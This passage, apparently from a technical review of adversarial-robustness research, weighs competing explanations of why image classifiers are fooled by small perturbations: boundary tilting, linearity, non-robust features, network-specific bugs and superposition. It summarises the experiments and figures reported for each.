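Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary lies too close to the data. They compare other classifiers with one that assigns each image to the class with the nearer mean, which puts the boundary midway between the two means. If the images barely vary in some other direction, as with a pixel that is almost always black, giving weight to that direction tilts the boundary towards the data but changes few labels. When the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of labels but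 reduces the distance from each class mean to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, overfitting caused this tilt. They replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise. A classifier with a suitable penalty on large weights tilted by only 3% of a right angle. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted every training image, including the noise, and tilted by 97%. Barely visible, noise-like perturbations then fooled it, even though it was linear. On MNIST, weakening the penalty increased the tilt from 5% to 92% of a right angle, and the error rate on new digits was lowest at a tilt between these two.

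Boundary tilting explains why some linear classifiers are vulnerable and others are not, which dimension alone does not explain. It is compatible with Goodfellow's arithmetic, because weights on directions in which the data barely vary add to the attacker's shift but do little to separate the classes. Tanay and Griffin's hypothesis that overfitting also causes adversarial examples in deep networks is harder to reconcile with transfer. Networks trained on separate halves of the data would overfit different images, so their boundaries would presumably tilt in different directions. The networks could still share errors if the directions in which the data barely vary are the same in both halves.

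### How linear networks are near an image

A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of very many small regions, and its slope changes where two regions meet. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every one of these changes on the straight line between two inputs. They took the linearity view to depend on an image and its FGSM version being in the same region, but found that the line between them crosses many regions. In one set of tests on ordinary networks, a line in the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction, although for about a quarter of the images it crossed no more.

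This result does not rule out approximate linearity, because the slope may change only slightly from one region to the next. In Bubeck and colleagues' proof for random ReLU networks, the gradient can jump over very short distances and still be nearly constant over the longer distance that an attack covers. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this weaker assumption by comparing the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average error was more than 250%, so the first gradient poorly predicts the later ones.

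That is serious evidence against approximate linearity in every direction. It is weaker evidence against the explanation of adversarial examples, which depends only on the slope along the attack's path. Thousands of gradient components could change while their combined effect along that path remained harmful. A more direct test would compare the rise in loss predicted from the initial gradient with the actual rise.

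Another difficulty, noted by Salvatore and colleagues, is that PGD is more effective than FGSM. If the loss were linear throughout the perturbation budget, FGSM would already find the worst perturbation, so further steps would not help. Curvature must therefore matter, especially for networks trained on FGSM examples, which become fairly resistant to one-step attacks but still fail under PGD. Curvature can explain less of the vulnerability of ordinary networks, because a single step already caused errors on almost nine images in ten at the budgets Goodfellow's team used.

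Adversarial training seems to be further evidence against the linearity view. If excess linearity caused adversarial examples, robust networks should be less linear. But Sotoudeh and Thakur found that their robust networks were more linear, with up to five times fewer linear regions over the same distance, and Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary.

The problem is probably steepness rather than linearity. To a first approximation, an attacker can raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. A network whose output is almost constant around each image has a small gradient, and it is also nearly linear there. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, a deep network can be flat near its training images and still give different answers to different images, which a linear classifier can't do. A robust network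 therefore has to be nonlinear between the classes, but it can be nearly linear close to each image.

### Testing nonlinear classifiers

An RBF network's nonlinearity should help it resist adversarial examples, because its score for a class falls towards zero as an input moves away from the central pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one that misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in these errors was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test images. But such networks generalize poorly, and when the researchers built deeper models with enough of this nonlinearity to resist attack, the error rates were high even on the training data. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to perturb.

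The history of malware and spam detection is a reason to be cautious about apparent robustness of this kind. Biggio and Roli recount that early attacks on linear spam filters changed the words with the largest weights first. Defenders responded by spreading the weight more evenly, so that spammers had to change more words. This doesn't help against many tiny changes, because for a given ℓ2 norm of the weights, ‖w‖₁ is largest when they are all the same size. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov's nonlinear PDF detector, a support vector machine that used RBFs, seemed almost immune to attack. They later evaded nonlinear detectors with the gradient attack from Biggio's group. FGSM may similarly understate the vulnerability of an RBF network, because the network's output is nearly flat far from its central patterns.

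In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tried to isolate the effect of linearity. They trained networks of the same design on MNIST with different penalties on large weights, then attacked them with FGSM. Stronger penalties made the networks less confident in their wrong answers but had no consistent effect on accuracy under attack. This result follows from the linear formula if the penalty mainly shrinks all the weights in proportion. Halving every weight and the threshold halves both the score's distance from the threshold and the attacker's shift, so the network misclassifies the same images with lower confidence. The experiment therefore varied the size of the weights more than the linearity of the network.

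Li and colleagues then replaced the final layer with one that compares an image's features with stored patterns and does not force the class probabilities to add up to 1. As the attack grew stronger, these networks kept much higher accuracy and their confidence fell. This suggests that a linear final layer contributes to the problem, possibly together with the rule that probabilities must add up to 1. But Li and colleagues used a weak attack to keep the differences between networks visible, and the new final layer may have protected the networks only by making their gradients less useful to FGSM.

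## The non-robust features view: useful patterns that are easily changed

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The linearity view explains how many small changes can add up, but not why a network gives weight to patterns that are so easy to change. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that these patterns help to classify ordinary images. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses any pattern that predicts the label, including ones that people can't see.

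Their definitions assume two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it remains useful when an attacker makes the worst change within the budget:

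E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average under attack is negative because the attacker can reverse its relation to the label.

Suppose f measures an image's position along one direction in input space, divided by the standard deviation σ of the data in that direction. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift f by up to ε/σ, which lowers the average from ρ to ρ − ε/σ. With ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the average under attack is 0.4 if σ is 5 but −4.5 if σ is 0.1. The non-robust features in this example therefore lie in directions where the images barely vary, and in Tanay and Griffin's account these same directions tilt the boundary. They attribute the tilt to overfitting, whereas Ilyas and colleagues claim that such features also predict the labels of new images.

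Ilyas and colleagues worked out what robust training does to these features when each class has a normal distribution. The classifier's weight on a direction is the class mean in that direction divided by the variance it has learned there. For a true variance s, robust training learns the larger value

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ falls as the budget grows. If 1/λ is 0.1, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, which lowers the weight by 16%. A variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137, which divides the weight by nearly 14. The classifier thus gives up some accuracy by largely ignoring an informative direction. This cost is not inevitable, however. Ilyas and colleagues also constructed data on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training finds one that is only accurate.

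### Filtering out the non-robust features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make a network robust even when it is trained on them in the standard way. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 to select the robust ones. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps, until the robust network's penultimate layer produced nearly the same numbers as it did for x. They gave the new image the label of x. It should contain the features of x that the robust network uses, while its other features come from the random starting image and have no relation to the label.

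As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. They then trained new networks in the ordinary way on each set of images and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
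| Ordinary, on images from the robust filter | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images from the ordinary filter | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained on the images from the robust filter gained some robustness even though its training involved no attacks. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as on the training method. But at the larger budget the network had less than a third of the robust accuracy that adversarial training gave, and later tests were even less favourable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured only 12.37% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a network trained on such images, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. In a replication reported in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2%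 and 61.6% for their adversarially trained network.

Li and colleagues concluded that robust features may not be enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues argue that the filter does not work as intended, because a new network can learn non-robust features from the filtered images. To check, they used the new network as a filter. The images it produced looked like their random starting images, as they do when the filter is an ordinary network. Crawford and colleagues also cite evidence that robust features consist partly of many non-robust ones. If so, no dataset could force a network to learn only the robust combination. The filtering experiment therefore shows that data matter, but it doesn't separate robust features from non-robust ones.

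### Learning from mislabelled adversarial images

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, to test whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. They chose a target class t for each training image, used PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to alter the image so that an ordinary network classified it as t, and then labelled it t. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, since a slightly noisy picture of a cat might be labelled "deer". Finally, they trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

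In the random-target version, t is a random class, so a picture's visible content is unrelated to its label. The new network correctly classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would give 10%. On a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9%.

In the fixed-target version, t is always the next class in the list, so every cat image is labelled deer and every bird image is labelled cat. The visible content predicts the training label, but a network that relied on it would call cats deer at test time and get almost everything wrong. The new network was still right on 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and 64.4% of ImageNet test images. On CIFAR-10 it gave the shifted label 16.2% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues also made the perturbations with a robust network, which is rarely fooled by such small changes. The network trained on those images was right on 5.8% of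 test images and gave the shifted label on 65.5%.

This is hard to explain if adversarial examples are only blind spots. If the first network's wrong labels were arbitrary, learning them would not help a second network recognise cats in unaltered images. The second network did learn to recognise them, so the perturbations must contain information about what cats look like in ordinary images. A blind-spot theory could explain this only by adding that networks label the empty regions according to patterns they learned from real data.

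The linearity view explains the result more easily. In a linear classifier, perturbing an input towards a class moves it along that class's weights, so a new classifier trained on perturbations with random targets would learn roughly the same weights and reach similar accuracy. The two views are compatible here, because weights that are predictive but fragile are non-robust features.

Non-robust features could also explain transfer. Networks trained on separate samples of the same data should find many of the same predictive patterns, so a perturbation that reverses these patterns should fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images made for one ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when given ordinary training instead. With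 only five designs, this evidence is only suggestive.

### Leaks and bugs

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on this work, with replies. One concern was that the perturbations might contain faint robust features. For example, a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs is clearly robust if an attacker can shift it by only 0.1. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then shifts it by 0.1 towards whichever label the image received, and a network can learn from this small correlation. With fixed targets, a dog relabelled as a cat has a value of −0.9 instead of −1, so the feature still strongly indicates a dog, contrary to the new label.

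*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured the leak by training a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. After training on the random-target images, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet result; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Some of the 23.5% is also due to chance. Still, it is a lower bound, since nonlinear robust features might reveal a larger leak. On the fixed-target images, the same method gave 6.81%, which is below chance, so Goh found no evidence of a leak there. The 43.7% result from the fixed-target images is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% from the random-target images.

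Nakkiran raised a different objection, that some adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked one CIFAR-10 network while using ten others to keep the attack from transferring. Each step lowered the sum of two losses:

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y).

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the target class t, and the second keeps the other networks fᵢ on the correct class y. With ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 8/255, this attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of its examples produced the target label in a newly trained network. Ordinary PGD succeeded 99.6% of the time, and 52.1% of its examples transferred.

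Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with the non-transferring examples. The network trained on them classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for the one trained on PGD examples. It gave the shifted label on 75.9% of images, which it had learned to do from the visible content. The attack's second term also rewards changes that strengthen the correct class, so the perturbations might contain some features of the target class that these changes outweigh. But a perturbation can fool the original network without containing enough of those features for another network to learn from them or be fooled by them.

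Nakkiran's PGD results also weaken the claim that networks rely more on non-robust features than on visible ones. With ℓ∞ attacks, the new network gave the shifted label more often (40.4%) than the correct one (23.7%). With ℓ2 attacks at a budget of 2.5, it gave the correct label more often (33.2%) than the shifted one (27.3%). Which kind of feature has more influence seems to depend on the attack and the network.

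Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Each image was entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the images had the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained to fit 99.9% of 10,000 such images changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. Nakkiran suggests that overfitting could create adversarial examples because fitting the wrongly labelled images forces the network's output to change sharply over short distances.

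In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do or that the data alone are responsible. They argued that fixing the bugs in a network will therefore not remove its vulnerability. They also counted Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer, since examples that taught a new network nothing about the correct classes also failed to fool other networks.

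The definition of a non-robust feature held up less well in the exchange. Goh pointed out in a second comment that adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one can produce a sum that counts as useful and non-robust. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because, under it, every dataset has non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues accepted Goh's point but replied that their experiment excludes such sums, because an attack would reverse only the useless part and the new network would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong class. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the formal definition would suggest.

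### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial examples change useful features and how many exploit bugs in a single network. They trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. For each adversarial example, they measured how far this average output differed from its value on the original image, and divided by the typical distance between natural images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation moved the average output about as far as a real change of class would, while a score near 0 means that it exploited a quirk of the attacked network.

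For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under PGD, 64.3% of successful examples scored below 0.1 at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, compared with 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs therefore seem to need smaller perturbations, while larger budgets let PGD change the features that networks share. Bugs still exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran found them for nearly every image by searching for them. For an adversarially trained network, 36.6% of successful examples at 8/255 still scored below 0.1.

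The two kinds also behave differently. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to adversarial examples made at 16/255. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of the non-transferring ones returned to the correct label. They also tested sharpness-aware minimization, a training method designed to find weights that can be changed slightly with little increase in the loss. It reduced bugs, lowering the share of low-scoring examples at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but left the shared non-robust features as fragile as before. The average ℓ2 perturbation needed to change those features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

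This measure treats agreement among networks as a sign that a feature is in the data. But networks with the same design and training method could also share quirks unrelated to the data, which the measure would count as features. Including networks of other designs would make the measure stricter.

Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features should count as features. They used images from the ordinary filter to train networks by supervised classification and by three methods that learn without labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. For each method, they measured how accurately a simple classifier could use what the network had learned, compared with the same method trained on natural images. In the worst case, non-robust features kept 30.7% of the natural-image accuracy on CIFAR-10, while robust features kept 79.1%. Adversarial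 examples also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the networks had the same design.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This limits how well such features can explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on the same images by different methods seem to rely on different fragile patterns. The conclusion is consistent with the original claim, which was only that these patterns predict labels. A network trained without labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern when most of its task depends on the visible content.

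### Superposition

The superposition account of Gorton and Lewis looks for the cause in how a network stores its features. Suppose that a layer has n units and represents each feature i by a direction fᵢ in the n-dimensional space of their activations. Only n directions can all be at right angles to each other, so if the layer stores more than n features, some must overlap. When several features are active with strengths aᵢ, they change the network's reading of a target feature by

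Σᵢ aᵢ⟨fᵢ, f_target⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the overlap between two directions. On ordinary images few features are active at once, and the network can learn a threshold that suppresses the small sum. An attacker can activate many features slightly, all with the same effect on the target. These small effects add up as pixel changes do in a linear classifier, and the errors can grow from layer to layer.

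Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature appeared, since a network can store more features when they rarely occur together. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to a perturbation 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison the ordinary network had twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the pattern of overlaps probably matters as well as the amount.

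The evidence from real networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis studied versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that were adversarially trained at different budgets. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features, and took a larger reconstruction error as a sign of more superposition. The more robust networks had smaller errors. In the last stage of the network, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images did, but FGSM examples activated only 1.02 times as many.

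Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot vary superposition in a real network, so they can't show that it causes the vulnerability there or how much it contributes. The non-robust features view also predicts their ResNet18 result. If adversarial training makes a network discard fragile features, the network has fewer features to store, and the reduction in superposition could be a by-product. It is also harder to explain through superposition why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because interference would have to be similar in networks trained separately. If networks packed unrelated features together arbitrarily, we would expect each to have its own weak points.

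There is now a dispute over whether image classifiers rely on superposition at all. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for why neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 often seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata blames design problems that overloaded the later layers. After changes to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this explanation a working hypothesis. If it is right, the superposition account loses some of its standard evidence, but neurons that each respond to one clear thing could still have many small overlaps for an attacker to add up. Comparing the robust accuracy of the original and redesigned versions would test the superposition account more directly.

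Findings from language models have less bearing on the question. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But the same neuron could contribute to unrelated facts on different occasions, such as one that added the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Superposition also predicts that features sharing a neuron will rarely be active together on ordinary inputs, since this limits interference between them. An attacker would look for the exceptions, so a low rate in ordinary text is weak evidence about the worst case.
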